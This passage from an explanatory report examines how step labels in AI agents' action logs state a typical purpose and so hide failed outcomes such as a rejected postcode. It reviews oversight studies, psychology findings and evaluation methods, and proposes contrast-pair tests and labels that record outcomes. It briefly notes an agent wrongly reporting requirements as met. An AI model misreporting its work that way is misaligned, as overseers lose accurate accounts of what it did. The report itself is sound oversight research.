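| Average time to catch one | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting an incorrect answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Confidence when accepting a correct answer (1 to 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |

The counts in the second row follow from the published percentages and averages. Participants caught errors faster with the new interface, but didn't catch more of them. Their accuracy rose slightly only because they rejected fewer correct answers.

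The change in confidence is more worrying. With the ordinary interface, participants felt less sure about the incorrect answers they accepted than about the correct ones, and they could have used that doubt to decide which answers to check again. With the new interface, they no longer felt less sure about the incorrect answers.

One likely reason is that the requirements had green check marks. The researchers based these on the agent's own account, so participants saw a check mark even when the agent had wrongly reported a requirement as met, which in effect marked a false label as correct. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the check marks may have contributed to the higher confidence.

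With so few participants, the estimates are imprecise. The increase in confidence about missed errors had a standardized effect size of 0.85, which is large by convention, but its 95% confidence interval ran from 0.01 to 1.88. The interval for the time saved in catching errors included zero. The setting may also have made people more careful than usual. Participants knew their job was to judge the answers, and many used the browser to do the task themselves. Several said they wouldn't go to such trouble in everyday life.

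None of the three studies varied the step labels while keeping everything else the same. Participants could also see plans, screenshots and final answers. The studies are direct evidence that people miss errors when they review an agent's work, but they don't show how many of those errors a better label would have exposed.

The agent ran on GPT-4o in the second study and GPT-5 in the third. Newer agents make fewer mistakes, but readers who rarely see a false label have less reason to suspect the next one.

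### Remembering what usually happens

Older psychology experiments suggest why readers so easily accept a label that matches their expectations. The experiments used stories, trivia questions and requests at a photocopier, so they apply to step labels only by analogy.

Psychologists use "script" for a person's knowledge of how a routine activity usually goes. In *Scripts in Memory for Text*, Bower, Black and Turner (1979) first checked that people share this knowledge. They asked students to list what people generally do in a restaurant, at a lecture and in three other situations. The students listed 730 actions for the restaurant, and only four of these were each listed by just one student.

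The researchers then had 18 students read 18 short stories based on nine scripts. A story about a visit to the doctor might mention checking in and undressing but leave out the nurse taking the patient's blood pressure. After 20 minutes of other work, the students wrote down everything they remembered. When they had read only one story based on a script, 19% of the actions they recalled belonged to the script but had not been in the story. The share was 31% when they had also read a related story, such as one about a dentist, and 28% when they had read three related stories.

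The students recalled about two to four times as many actions from the story as they filled in from the script. But they filled in more when they had read related stories. This matters for logs because someone who reviews address changes every day has read many versions of the same story. They may later remember a confirmation page as part of today's log when it was only in yesterday's.

The basic finding has held up. In *Memory for scripts in young and older adults*, Light and Anderson cite several experiments in which people falsely recalled or recognized typical actions. They found the effect equally strong in both age groups.

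In a closer parallel to labels that name a purpose, Owens, Bower and Black (1979, *The "soap opera" effect in story recall*) had people read about a character's dull daily activities. Only some readers knew what was worrying her, such as an unwanted pregnancy, and they later misremembered many of her neutral actions. A label such as "Switched deliveries to the new address" also gives readers a motive before they look at the clicks, and it could affect what they remember in a similar way.

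False memories are mainly a problem for people who read a log and report on it later, since someone with the log open can look at it again. Bower and colleagues also found that people remembered events that interfered with a character's goal better than ordinary script actions. A reader who saw the postcode error would therefore probably remember it, but the label makes them less likely to see it.

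### Wrong words that fit

People can also miss a mismatch while they are looking at the words. Erickson and Mattson (1981) asked questions such as "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?" Many people answer "two", even though they know that Noah took the animals. In the first experiment, a computer displayed each question for five seconds, and participants answered as though nothing was wrong 52.3% of the time. That average comes from only four misleading questions.

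In a second experiment, Erickson and Mattson turned the questions into statements and asked people to judge whether they were true. Participants still accepted 26.5% of the false statements, even though checking them was their only task. This rate was lower than for the questions, but the change in task may not explain the whole difference, because participants read the statements in a booklet instead of on a screen.

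This effect has replicated well. Later experimenters asked people what famous line Louis Armstrong said when he first set foot on the moon, and people missed this error about as often as the one about Moses.

Readers miss an error only if it fits its surroundings. According to *The Moses illusion*, the effect disappears if the question names Nixon instead of Moses. The article favors a two-stage explanation, in which people first roughly compare the question with what they know, then inspect the wording carefully only if that comparison suggests a problem. Moses passes the rough comparison because he and Noah are both Old Testament figures who received commands from God involving water. A Carnegie Mellon University page about the psychologist Lynne Reder's research adds that the rest of the question strongly activates the familiar story, which hides the one part that doesn't belong.

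A reader making a rough comparison would also accept "Switched deliveries to the new address", because everything in it fits the address page except the claim that the switch took place. The reader would notice "Booked a flight to Lisbon", just as people notice the error when a question about Noah's ark names Nixon instead of Noah.

Readers of a log don't know that the site rejected the postcode, so they can't correct the label from memory, whereas people answering the Moses question already knew about Noah. Reading the label carefully won't help them unless they also look at something other than the label.

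### Reasons that contain no information

A step label often gives a reason for clicks that would otherwise seem arbitrary. Some researchers have asked whether any reason reassures people, even one that tells them nothing.

The best-known experiment is by Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978), in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*. An experimenter approached 120 people at a university photocopier and asked to use it first. Some heard no reason, some an empty one ("because I have to make copies") and some a real one ("because I'm in a rush"). The favor counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and large if they had more.

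| Reason given | Agreed to a small favor | Agreed to a large favor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 24% |
| Empty | 93% | 24% |
| Real | 94% | 42% |

The empty reason worked as well as the real one when the favor was small, but no better than giving no reason when the favor was large. Langer and colleagues concluded that people respond to the familiar form of a request until complying takes some effort, and then start to consider the content of the reason.

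Popular accounts usually leave out the large favor, and the evidence is weaker than you might expect from such a famous study. In *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024), the statistician Andrew Gelman went over the study's numbers. Each small-favor group had only 15 or 16 people. Across both sizes of favor, 37.5% of people agreed when given no reason and 50% when given an empty one, a difference of 12.5 percentage points with a standard error of about 11.

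In *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984), the psychologist Folkes reported three more studies at photocopiers. Two of them, with 42 and 96 people, compared her requests with the original ones, and neither replicated the original finding. People were less willing to agree when the reason was poor, such as not wanting to wait, which suggests that they were listening. The studies were not exact repetitions. Langer and colleagues replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not, which is a much more modest claim than the one the experiment is known for.

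Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tested the idea on software. Thirty people used a mock-up of an app that recommends meals, ten with no explanations, ten with empty ones and ten with real ones. An empty explanation might be that the app needed certain details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". On a five-point scale, median agreement with a statement of trust in the algorithm was 3 without explanations, 4 with empty ones and 5 with real ones. On most other questions, empty and real explanations scored about equally well.

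The app also recommended a salad for someone who disliked salad. Nobody in the group without explanations chose it, compared with four people in each of the other groups. But one of the supposedly empty explanations was that the recommended meal would give the best result, which is a reason to choose the salad. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of an explanation without content.

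Larger experiments have had mixed results. In *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025), 189 people practiced choosing the best age to claim US retirement benefits. Participants were equally satisfied with an AI agent whether its explanations were useful or empty, but only the useful ones improved their choices in a later test. People given empty explanations were no more satisfied with the practice than people given none. An earlier experiment with chess puzzles, *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), also found no significant difference in satisfaction between useful and empty explanations, and no clear advantage of empty ones over none.

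In other studies, people's behavior didn't follow the explanations. *My, my, how can I resist you?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2023) asked 80 people whether songs had come first or last in the Eurovision Song Contest, then showed them predictions from a supposed AI that was right half the time. Seven of the 40 people who also read invented explanations changed an answer to match the AI at least once, compared with ten of the 40 who read none. Those who read explanations reported slightly more trust, but neither difference was statistically significant. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019), explanations never raised reported trust, and people distrusted a very inaccurate classifier whatever explanation came with it.

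These experiments suggest that how satisfied people feel with an explanation is a poor guide to whether it is useful or empty. They give much less support to the idea that any explanation will increase trust. The people who distrusted the inaccurate classifier could see its mistakes, whereas a reader who sees only a step label has no comparable evidence.

Automated readers may react to explanations too. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) had language models judge energy forecasts. Written explanations raised the models' stated confidence but didn't make them more accurate on any of five tasks. A control experiment traced the increase in confidence to the presence of text rather than its content.

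### When trusting the label makes sense

Accepting labels without checking them is arguably often reasonable rather than careless, even though it will occasionally mislead readers. Checking takes time, most labels are right, and a person who verified every step might as well do the work without an agent.

The argument can be made exact. Let p be the probability that a label is wrong in a way that matters, r the probability that a check would reveal it, L the loss that the reader would then avoid, and c the cost of the check. Checking pays when

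p × r × L > c,

so the smallest loss that justifies a check is c / (p × r).

In the earlier count of 1,000 address changes, the fixed label was right 90% of the time. Only the 60 rejected postcodes would result in a parcel going to the wrong address, so for someone who cares about the parcels, p is 6%. Suppose a check takes one minute. The table gives the smallest loss, in minutes of the reader's time, that would make the check worthwhile. The table also includes the stricter site that rejected 300 postcodes, and a less thorough reader who finds 54% of errors, the rate at which participants caught incorrect answers in the third Magentic-UI study.

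| Rejected postcodes | Check always reveals the error | Check reveals 54% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| 60 of 1,000 | 17 minutes | 31 minutes |
| 300 of 1,000 | 3.3 minutes | 6.2 minutes |

A lost parcel would probably take more than half an hour of phone calls to sort out, so checking would be worthwhile in all four cells. If the step only changed the font in a private note, checking would not be worthwhile in any of them. Some people in the Magentic-UI studies reasoned this way. One had asked for all the tuna appetizers on a recipe site, noticed that the agent had found only five of six, and thought this was probably good enough.

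*Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (2025) offers a more general defense, arguing that people may have to trust AI because it is difficult to explain. This argument is more convincing for a model's inner workings than for a step in a log. A reader can check whether a shop accepted a postcode without understanding the model, often with one screenshot or a second visit to the address page.

The policy depends on knowing p, which is hard to learn when labels name a typical purpose. After the shop tightens its postcode check, readers who never check the labels will keep assuming that p is 6% until parcels start to go missing. A few spot checks can also miss the problem. If one label in ten is false, a reader who checks 20 at random has a 12% chance of finding no false ones.

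Trusting a whole log is also riskier than trusting one label. If each label independently has a 10% chance of being false, a 20-step session has an 88% chance of containing at least one false label. This matters most when later steps build on earlier ones. One uncorrected date made the agent's report on the expense claim wrong.

Some people read a log to find the steps that failed, e.g. a tester looking for a bug or an auditor checking an agent before it gets access to customer accounts. The 90% accuracy doesn't help them, because the fixed label identified none of the exceptions.

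## Why common accuracy checks pass these labels

Developers can score a labeler on recorded sessions before anyone relies on it. Three common checks are to compare each label with a written description of the user's goal, to see whether the logged actions fit the label, and to count how many labels are right in an ordinary log. The table applies these checks to "Switch deliveries to the new address", using the shares from the earlier count of 1,000 address changes. The middle columns are predictions based on how the checks work, not measurements.

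| Case | Is the label right? | Similarity to the user's stated goal | Do the actions fit? | Share of an ordinary log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: deliveries switched | Yes | High | Yes | 90% |
| B: postcode rejected | No | High | Yes | 6% |
| C: address already on file | No | High | Yes | 2.5% |
| D: price check | No | Probably lower | Yes | 1.5% |

### Similarity to a reference goal

*Abstracting Cross-Domain Action Sequences into Interpretable Workflows* (Verma and Counts, 2026) tested a tool called WorkflowView on 2,022 web tasks from Mind2Web. The language model GPT-4o received each session as a list of clicks and typed text, without screenshots. With one prompt, it described the actions in detail. With a second, it condensed that description into a short task, under the instruction to "focus on the end goal, not the individual steps".

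To score the result, Verma and Counts used an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers, or vector, so that texts with related meanings get similar vectors. The cosine similarity of two vectors u and v is

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

which equals 1 when they point in the same direction. The generated descriptions had an average similarity of 0.91 to the tasks that people had been assigned.

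This score measures how closely the label's wording resembles that of the assigned task. The task would be the same in cases A and B, so the same label would get the same score in both, whatever the site did with the postcode.

One of the published examples has the same gap. The user fills in a hotel booking form for Jakarta and types 1234 as the card number, and the log ends with a click on an unnamed icon. WorkflowView's description begins "Book a hotel in Jakarta", which matches the assigned task and so describes the aim correctly. But a real hotel site would almost certainly refuse a four-digit card number, and the log contains no confirmation, so the match is not evidence that anyone booked a room.

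Verma and Counts also found that the correct task was the closest match to the generated description 86% of the time among all the tasks and 92% of the time among tasks on the same website. These results are more informative than the 0.91 because they show that the descriptions distinguish one task from another. However, the alternatives were always different tasks, never the same task with a different outcome.

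A true label could score worse than a false one. "Tried to switch deliveries, but the site rejected the postcode" contains a fact that the assigned task lacks, which will probably lower its similarity to the task. Replacing "switched" with "did not switch" may have little effect on the score. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) compared the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with its negation and with a paraphrase that people had rated almost equivalent. Eight of nine embedding models placed the negation closer to the original than the paraphrase was, and the ninth scored the two equally. Over a larger set of near-equivalent pairs, though, the paraphrase was closer about 77% of the time.

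Cao didn't test the embedding model that WorkflowView used, so the size of the effect there is unknown. The experiments also showed that some models give similarities of 0.6 or more to sentences that people consider very different. A score of 0.91 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how an unrelated description would score.

The similarity check is more likely to catch the error in case D. If the reference goal is to find out the shipping price, a label about switching deliveries should score lower. But a low score can have other causes, as Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) found with *Act2Intention*, a benchmark of phone use. Whenever participants switched apps, a dialog box asked them what they intended to do there. They wrote these reference goals before most of the actions, so the goals couldn't include the outcomes.

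After further training on the benchmark, a small Qwen model divided 100% of the test sessions into the right steps, but its labels had an average similarity of only 0.49 to the participants' goals. Yan and colleagues examined the lowest-scoring quarter of 100 correctly divided recordings by hand, sorting the labels by whether they were too general, omitted details, used different wording or were wrong. Most were too general or omitted details. If the goal was "Order a no-ice Starbucks Latte via Meituan", for example, "Order a coffee" would lose points despite naming the right purpose.

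In case B, the vague but true label "Edit account details" could easily score below "Switch deliveries to the new address". A developer who chose between labelers by similarity would then pick the one that makes the error.

### Whether the actions fit the label

A check of the label against the log itself seems more promising. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* used one to validate its toolkit for turning recordings into labeled steps. The recordings came from 48 sessions by people and 64 by agents, on 16 work tasks. The toolkit works as follows:

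1. It merges runs of key presses and scrolls, which cut the average human recording from about 5,831 actions to 981.
2. It splits the recording wherever two consecutive screenshots differ sharply in their pixels.
3. A language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, joins neighboring segments that belong together. Widening columns and bolding a header row, for instance, become "apply formatting to data sheet".
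4. The same model writes a goal for each step and summarizes these into goals for larger steps, up to the whole task.

To check the labels, the researchers gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet each step's goal and actions, along with a screenshot from every tenth action. The model answered YES if the actions were consistent with the goal and NO otherwise. On average, 92.8% of steps in human recordings and 95.6% of steps in agent recordings passed.

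Under the prompt's rule, the answer is YES "as long as it attempts to progress towards the goal", even if the actions have not achieved the goal yet. "Switch deliveries to the new address" therefore passes in case B, because the user attempted the switch. It should also pass in C and D, where the user performed the same four actions.

The sampled screenshots probably wouldn't show the rejection anyway. A step with four actions may contribute one screenshot or none, and the site's response may appear only in the next step, as in AgentNet. Even a clear screenshot of the error message wouldn't change the answer, because a failed attempt still counts as an attempt. To catch case B, the check would need both the later screenshot and a different question.

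This analysis of the measure doesn't show that any of the toolkit's labels were wrong. The question suits the researchers' aim of comparing how people and agents approach the same work. For that purpose, an attempted step should count as the same step as a completed one. They measured success separately, and agents scored 47.3% on average against 84.6% for people. The agents' labels still passed the consistency check slightly more often than people's, so a high pass rate is compatible with a lot of failed work.

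The researchers also compared the model's answers with human judgments and reported a Cohen's kappa of 0.637. Kappa corrects agreement for chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ the rate expected by chance. The correction matters here because nearly every answer is YES. If the model and the people each answered YES for 93% of steps, they would agree on about 87% by chance, and a kappa of 0.637 would mean that they agreed on about 95%. That is good agreement. But people who apply the same rule will also pass the rejected postcode, so their agreement can't show whether the rule covers outcomes.

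Asking about the outcome directly would help, although models can be lenient there too. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found this with their judge of agents' claims, and FaithDetector, which has to cite evidence for each claim, was more accurate. The test also needs realistic failures. In *WONDERBREAD*, a benchmark of recorded office workflows, Wornow, Narayan and colleagues (2024) had models judge whether a recording achieved its goal, and the best F1 was 0.90. But all the original recordings were correct, so the researchers made the negative examples by cutting recordings short or shuffling their frames. An address change that stops before Save is easy to recognize as incomplete, whereas case B contains all four actions in the usual order.

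### Overall accuracy on ordinary logs

Now suppose the developer has a perfect answer key, which marks the label wrong in B, C and D. If a share e of the steps are exceptions, then

accuracy = (1 − e) × accuracy on typical steps + e × accuracy on exceptions.

When exceptions are rare, the labeler's performance on them hardly affects overall accuracy. A few mistakes on typical steps can even outweigh it.

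A labeler that ignores the site's response can have higher overall accuracy than one that reads it. Cases A and B make up 960 of the 1,000 address changes, with 900 successes and 60 rejections. On these, a labeler that always reports a switch is right 900 times, or 93.8%. A second labeler reads the response and recognizes 71% of the rejections, but misreports 5% of the successes as rejections. It gets about 43 rejections and 855 successes right, a total of 898, or 93.5%.

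Most readers would be better off with the second labeler. Each of its 45 false alarms leads to a quick check, whereas each rejection reported as a success may lead to a lost parcel. The second labeler produces only about 17 of these false successes, compared with 60 for the fixed label.

Public datasets often contain fewer exceptions than real use because their creators remove them. *Mind2Web* (2023) checked 2,411 recorded tasks and discarded 61. Of the rest, it edited 390 descriptions to fit the recorded actions better and deleted unneeded steps from 187 recordings. Yan and colleagues removed 8,848 of 68,210 synthetic recordings because a language model judged that the actions hadn't achieved their goal, although their test data came from real users. Pillai and colleagues left out unclear screenshots.

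These choices are reasonable for training an agent or writing clear questions, but they remove steps where a typical purpose would be wrong, which raises the fixed label's accuracy.

One remedy is to report how well a labeler scores without any evidence. Wornow and colleagues had GPT-4 write out the steps of a workflow and compared them with a guide written by the person who had recorded it. GPT-4's F1 was 0.82 when it had the goal, screenshots and list of actions, and still 0.49 when it had only the goal, because a model that knows what someone wanted to do can guess many of the steps. The researchers also noticed that many of the steps the models invented seemed reasonable. A 90% accuracy for step labels would look much less impressive if a labeler that never saw a result also scored 90%.

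### A test with contrast pairs

A test for this error needs as many exceptions as typical cases, and the actions must not reveal which cases are exceptions. Contrast pairs meet both requirements. Each pair consists of two log segments with the same actions but a different outcome or purpose, so a template label would be the same for both.

No published test appears to apply this design to step labels for action logs. The closest test that uses software interfaces is *The GUI Is Not the State* (2026), which tests models that predict the next screen of an Android app. It has 800 pairs in which the current screen and the next action are identical, but something hidden differs. For example, the clipboard may hold different text when the user pastes. A model gets credit for a pair only if it predicts both results correctly.

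Given only the screen and the action, the two models tested got 0% of the pairs right. One of them still predicted 42% of the individual results in one category. Scoring pairs matters because a single guess can be right for one member but not for both. Given the true hidden state as well, the models got between 84% and 100% of the pairs right, depending on the category. The full session history helped much less, with results from 0% to 51%. The models often failed to use evidence in their input, and a labeler with a long log could fail in the same way.

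In *Using Mutation-Analysis to Examine an LLM's Ability to Summarize Code*, Khatib, Vasilescu and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing labels. They changed a small part of a program, had a model summarize both versions, and checked whether a person could identify the change from the summaries. In one program, they changed a function that returned the smallest item in a collection so that it returned the last item. GPT-4 gave both versions the same summary, which said that the function returns the smallest element.

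GPT-4's summaries reflected 49.3% of 150 changes to programs written by people, and the newer GPT-5.2's reflected 85.3%. Most of these programs were short and had a single function. On a separate set, GPT-4's rate fell from 76.5% for single functions to 17.3% for programs that run several processes at once. Some failed summaries were too abstract to mention the changed part, while others described what the original program did. A step label can fail in the same two ways.

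For action logs, the test could work as follows:

1. Record the same actions twice, once with each outcome. A test site could accept a postcode in one run and reject it in the other.
2. Have people confirm that the log contains enough evidence to tell the two segments apart. Without it, no labeler could pass.
3. Give the labeler the segments one at a time, in random order and in separate sessions, without file names or other hints about which is which.
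4. Have a judge who doesn't know the outcomes record what each label claims: that the switch happened, that it failed, or neither.
5. Compare the claims with the true outcomes, pair by pair.

Counting every changed label as a success would be a mistake, since a label can change in the wrong direction. A labeler could also catch every rejection by reporting failure everywhere. The score therefore needs a penalty for false alarms:

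score = share of failures reported as failures − share of successes reported as failures.

Suppose there are 100 pairs, each with one accepted and one rejected postcode, and every label claims either success or failure. A pair can then turn out in four ways. Both labels are right, both claim success, both claim failure, or the two are reversed. The labeler catches the rejection when both are right or both claim failure. It raises a false alarm when both claim failure or the two are reversed. The pairs in which both claim failure cancel out in the subtraction, so

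score = (pairs with both right − reversed pairs) / all pairs.

The table compares five invented labelers. The last column gives the overall accuracy that each would have on the 960 ordinary address changes.

| Labeler | Both right | Both claim success | Both claim failure | Reversed | Score | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always reports a switch | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 93.8% |
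| Always reports failure | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 6.3% |
| Tosses a coin | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 0 | 50% |
| Suspects failure too often | 38 | 2 | 57 | 3 | 0.35 | 43.4% |
| Reads the site's response | 68 | 27 | 3 | 2 | 0.66 | 93.5% |

The labeler that reports failure too often catches 95 of the 100 rejections, more than any other except the one that always reports failure. But it also reports 60 of the 100 successes as failures, which lowers its score to 0.35. The last labeler catches only 71 rejections but reports only 5 successes as failures. It narrowly lost to the fixed label on ordinary accuracy, but its score here is clearly higher. With 100 pairs, the 95% confidence interval for its score is about 0.56 to 0.76, narrow enough to distinguish it from the fixed label but not from a slightly better labeler.

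A vague label such as "Edited the address" doesn't specify either outcome. The developer should count these labels separately, because treating them as errors would reward labelers for guessing. People should be able to judge the labels consistently. Two of Khatib's co-authors independently classified 324 pairs of summaries and agreed on 96.6% of them.

Pairs of cases A and B test only whether the labeler detects a failure. Pairs of A with C or D depend on other evidence, so a labeler that reads error messages well could still do badly on them. Each kind of pair should therefore have its own score. Yin and colleagues' paired runs of web tasks could supply some of the material, although the agents' actions would have to be the same until the segment ends.

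Half the segments in the test are exceptions, so the score doesn't estimate how many labels will be wrong in use. To estimate that, the developer also needs to know how often each kind of exception occurs in real logs.

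## Writing labels that separate purpose from outcome

A labeler with room for only one short phrase will often state the purpose, which readers then mistake for the outcome. To avoid this, it can record the operation, outcome and purpose separately, then decide how much to display. It should record the operation first, because a model that has already decided on a purpose may interpret the rest of the log to fit it. In the video experiments, a list of recipe steps similarly led a model to ignore the clip.

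### Start with the operation

In the address example, "Submitted an address" is a safe description of the operation, but "Saved an address" is not, because the site saved nothing in case B.

*Inducing Task Models from Computer-Use Traces*, published in August 2026, describes Task Model Induction (TMI), a method that turns recordings of everyday computer work into a structured account of the tasks. For each recorded event, TMI prompts a model to describe "the local UI operation, not the user's broader task" and to write "not sure" if a detail isn't visible.

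Keeping the purpose in its own field helps, but it isn't enough to show the outcome. *FC-MIR* (2025), a system that makes suggestions based on phone screenshots, has a model summarize a session in two fields, "operation" and "intent". For case B, these could be "edited the address and tapped Save" and "change the delivery address". Both would be true, but the reader still wouldn't know that the site rejected the postcode.

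### Compare the state before and after

TMI gives a model the recorded operation for each event and the screenshots from before and after it. The model may use the later screenshot only to clarify what changed, not to infer why the user acted. If a shipping price appears after the click on Save, the model can record that a price appeared, but it can't yet infer that the user wanted to see one.

TMI next groups the events into meaningful actions, such as editing a file to revise some text. It works backward from the end of the session, because an action ends when something reaches a new state and only later events confirm that it did. For instance, if the user next corrects the postcode, the first save probably didn't work. TMI then works forward to group these actions into larger activities, because what came before shows when the user took up a new objective.

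The backward-pass prompt groups failed attempts with the operation the user was trying to complete. This works well when the user eventually succeeds. If the user gives up, the failure has no field of its own, although a note with supporting evidence may mention it. An activity's label names "the intended local outcome", so "Switch deliveries to the new address" would be an acceptable label for case B. TMI's way of collecting evidence is therefore more useful here than its label format.

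The researchers tested TMI on 38 recorded work sessions. GPT-5.5 judged whether each step description faithfully summarized what had happened, and 74.9% of TMI's descriptions passed. The strongest workflow-induction baseline, the toolkit from *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, scored 30.3%. With Claude Sonnet 5 as the judge, TMI's lead was much smaller, at 87.8% to 68.6%. When the researchers ran the whole method three more times, it averaged 69.1% under GPT-5.5.

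These scores don't directly measure how often a label gives a typical purpose instead of the actual one. A description can also fail because it is vague or includes an invented detail. The judge apparently read TMI's own text account of the activities rather than the screenshots, so it could not have detected an error in that account, such as a failed save recorded as successful. The results for stretches where people were correcting errors are more relevant because those stretches contain failed attempts. The pass rate for descriptions was 66.7% in those stretches, compared with 79.9% for straightforward work.

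A change on the screen may also be unrelated to the step. Pillai and colleagues point out that several user, agent or system events can occur between two screenshots. One way to deal with this is to describe the changes before judging the action. In *Reflection with Action-Induced Visual Differences for Desktop GUI Agents* (2026), numbered boxes mark the changed regions, and a second prompt has a model decide whether the action achieved its goal. That prompt presents the written description of the changes as "ABSOLUTE GROUND TRUTH", so a mistake in the description will probably carry over to the verdict.

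### Record the outcome, including "unknown"

The outcome should describe the direct effect of the operation, which the labeler can often establish without knowing the purpose. For a submitted address, four values are enough:

| Outcome | Evidence required |
|---|---|
| Succeeded | A confirmation, or the new address on the page when someone reopens it |
| Failed | An error message, or the old address on the reopened page |
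| Unchanged | The typed address was already on file before the click |
| Unknown | None of the above |

Labelers need an "unknown" label because the absence of an error doesn't establish success. In the earlier count of 900 successes and 60 rejections, suppose 95% of the successes show a confirmation, 80% of the rejections show an error, and the labeler reads every message correctly. Then 45 successes and 12 rejections show neither message. A labeler that counts these as successes will report 912 successes, 12 of them false. One that labels them "unknown" will report 855 successes, all true, and 57 unknowns. A reader who checks those 57 will find all 12 rejections.

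*EchoPath* (2026), which gives agents a memory of past runs, has a similar rule for success. Its step checker may mark a step as succeeded only if the expected result is visible in the later screenshot or other evidence proves it. The checker can also use "progressed" and "pending", which suit a page that is still loading, but it marks a step as "blocked" if the screen is unchanged. *OS-Themis* (2026), a system for judging agents' actions, has a checker that favors "failure" when the state is clearly unchanged. Those rules make sense for a click that should open a menu, but a successful save may leave the screen unchanged, so "unknown" would be the better value for a save.

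Hidden changes are the most serious difficulty for labels based on screenshots. The labeler needs to look somewhere else, because comparing two identical pictures more carefully won't reveal what changed. *SCOUT* (2026), which checks the work of computer-using agents, has a model write down what to verify before it sees any attempt at the task. The model lists each expected result, whether it would appear on screen or on disk, and a specific check that would show whether it occurred. For the address, the check could be to reopen the address page and read the postcode. Deciding this in advance also prevents the model from adjusting its standard to match what the agent did.

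In a test environment, the software can read the result directly. *ComponentBench* (2026), which tests agents on individual parts of an interface, checks the state after the agent has committed the change, for example by clicking Apply or Save. An address typed into the form but never saved would not count. Most labelers can't read a shop's database this way. If they are working from a recording, they also can't open the page as it was then, so "unknown" is the only accurate value for some of those steps.

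### Give the purpose with its source

A labeler can take a purpose from what the user or the agent said, or infer it from the log. The label should show which of these sources the labeler used, because they deserve different amounts of trust.

A user's request is the best source for a step's purpose, but it often describes a whole session. "Send my deliveries to my new flat" explains why an agent submitted an address, whereas with "Order these shoes as cheaply as possible", a labeler would have to infer the reason. An agent's stated goal can explain a single step, though it isn't evidence that the step worked. *OS-Themis* lets its checker use the agent's messages as context, but never as proof without visual confirmation.

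Cohen and colleagues discarded their model's guesses about intent. A labeler could instead keep such a guess and mark it "inferred". In the earlier count, an inferred purpose of switching deliveries would be right for 900 of the 915 new addresses that the site accepted, or 98%. The mark would appear on all 915 labels, so it wouldn't identify the 15 price checks. But readers would know that nobody had stated the purpose.

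### The four cases rewritten

The labels in the table replace "Switch deliveries to the new address". They apply when the labeler has evidence of each outcome and the user has stated the purpose. In D, the user stated it in a short note saved with the log.

| Case | Operation and outcome | Purpose (source) | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Submitted a new address. Succeeded: deliveries switched. | Send deliveries there (user's request) | 12 |
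| B | Submitted a new address. Failed: site rejected the postcode. | Send deliveries there (user's request) | 14 |
| C | Submitted an address. Unchanged: it was already on file. | Send deliveries there (user's request) | 14 |
| D | Submitted a new address. Succeeded: address saved, price shown. | See the shipping price (user's note) | 15 |

The reader learns from B's label that the parcels will still go to the old address and that someone needs to correct the postcode. C's label shows that the parcels were already going to the right place, so a missing parcel must have some other cause. D's label shows that the address on file may be one the user never meant to keep. An agent resuming the task from these labels could act on the same information, for example by restoring the old address before it orders anything.

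The new labels are at least twice as long as the original, which has six words. That adds a lot of reading to a session with 50 steps, and people already find such logs tiring. But the software doesn't have to display every field. If it shows the purpose only when the operation and outcome would suggest a different one, as in D, the average label length over the 1,000 address changes falls to 7.3 words. A click can open the full label.

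This display rule depends on a correct purpose for D. Without the user's note, the labeler would probably infer that the user wanted deliveries sent to the new address. The short label would then be "Submitted a new address. Succeeded: address saved, price shown." That label would be true, but the reader wouldn't learn that the change was temporary.

### Labels that decline to name a purpose

If a labeler has no good evidence of a purpose, it can leave the field empty. Some labels name no operation either. *Offloading Score* (Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), which estimates how much of a task people hand over to AI tools, used the toolkit from *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* to label recordings of 40 developers. The toolkit was set to split the recordings at smaller screen changes than usual to avoid losing any activity, and some of the resulting steps had labels such as "No meaningful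 action visible" and "Idle or non-captured actions with no significant changes".

The researchers removed these steps before the analysis, which made sense for what they wanted to measure. Their score is (m − n) / m, where n is the number of steps the person took with the tool and m is the estimated number without it. If n is 150 and m is 250, the score is 0.40. Twenty empty steps would add 20 to both numbers and lower the score to 0.37, even though the person's use of AI hadn't changed.

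A step that looks empty can still be useful to someone reading a log, depending on what the recorder captured. If the log contains no input and the screen only flickered, the label is clutter. If the log contains a click on Save and no visible response, "Clicked Save; result unknown" is one of the most useful labels in the session. A reasonable rule is to keep any step whose operation could have saved, sent, bought or deleted something, and to combine the others into a single line such as "No recorded activity for four minutes".

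"Idle or non-captured" also combines two situations that an auditor would want to distinguish. An idle user did nothing, but a user may have acted during a gap in the recording. If the recorder can detect that it stopped capturing, the step should be labeled as a gap.

Writing "purpose unknown" on every step without a stated purpose would also be clutter, and readers would soon ignore it. An empty purpose field is enough if readers know what it means. "Purpose unknown" is worth adding when the step had serious consequences and the log contains conflicting clues, for instance when a user saves a new address and restores the old one a minute later.

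### What checking every step would cost

The TMI sessions averaged about 1,300 events in 68 minutes. Checking each event with a separate model request would take about 1,300 requests per session, each with two screenshots. If an average step has four events, checking only completed steps would take about 325 requests. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) similarly compares screenshots from one milestone to the next. But this would miss an error message that appears briefly between two milestones, so the recorder should still keep the screenshot taken just after a save. Storing it takes few resources compared with having a model examine every screenshot.

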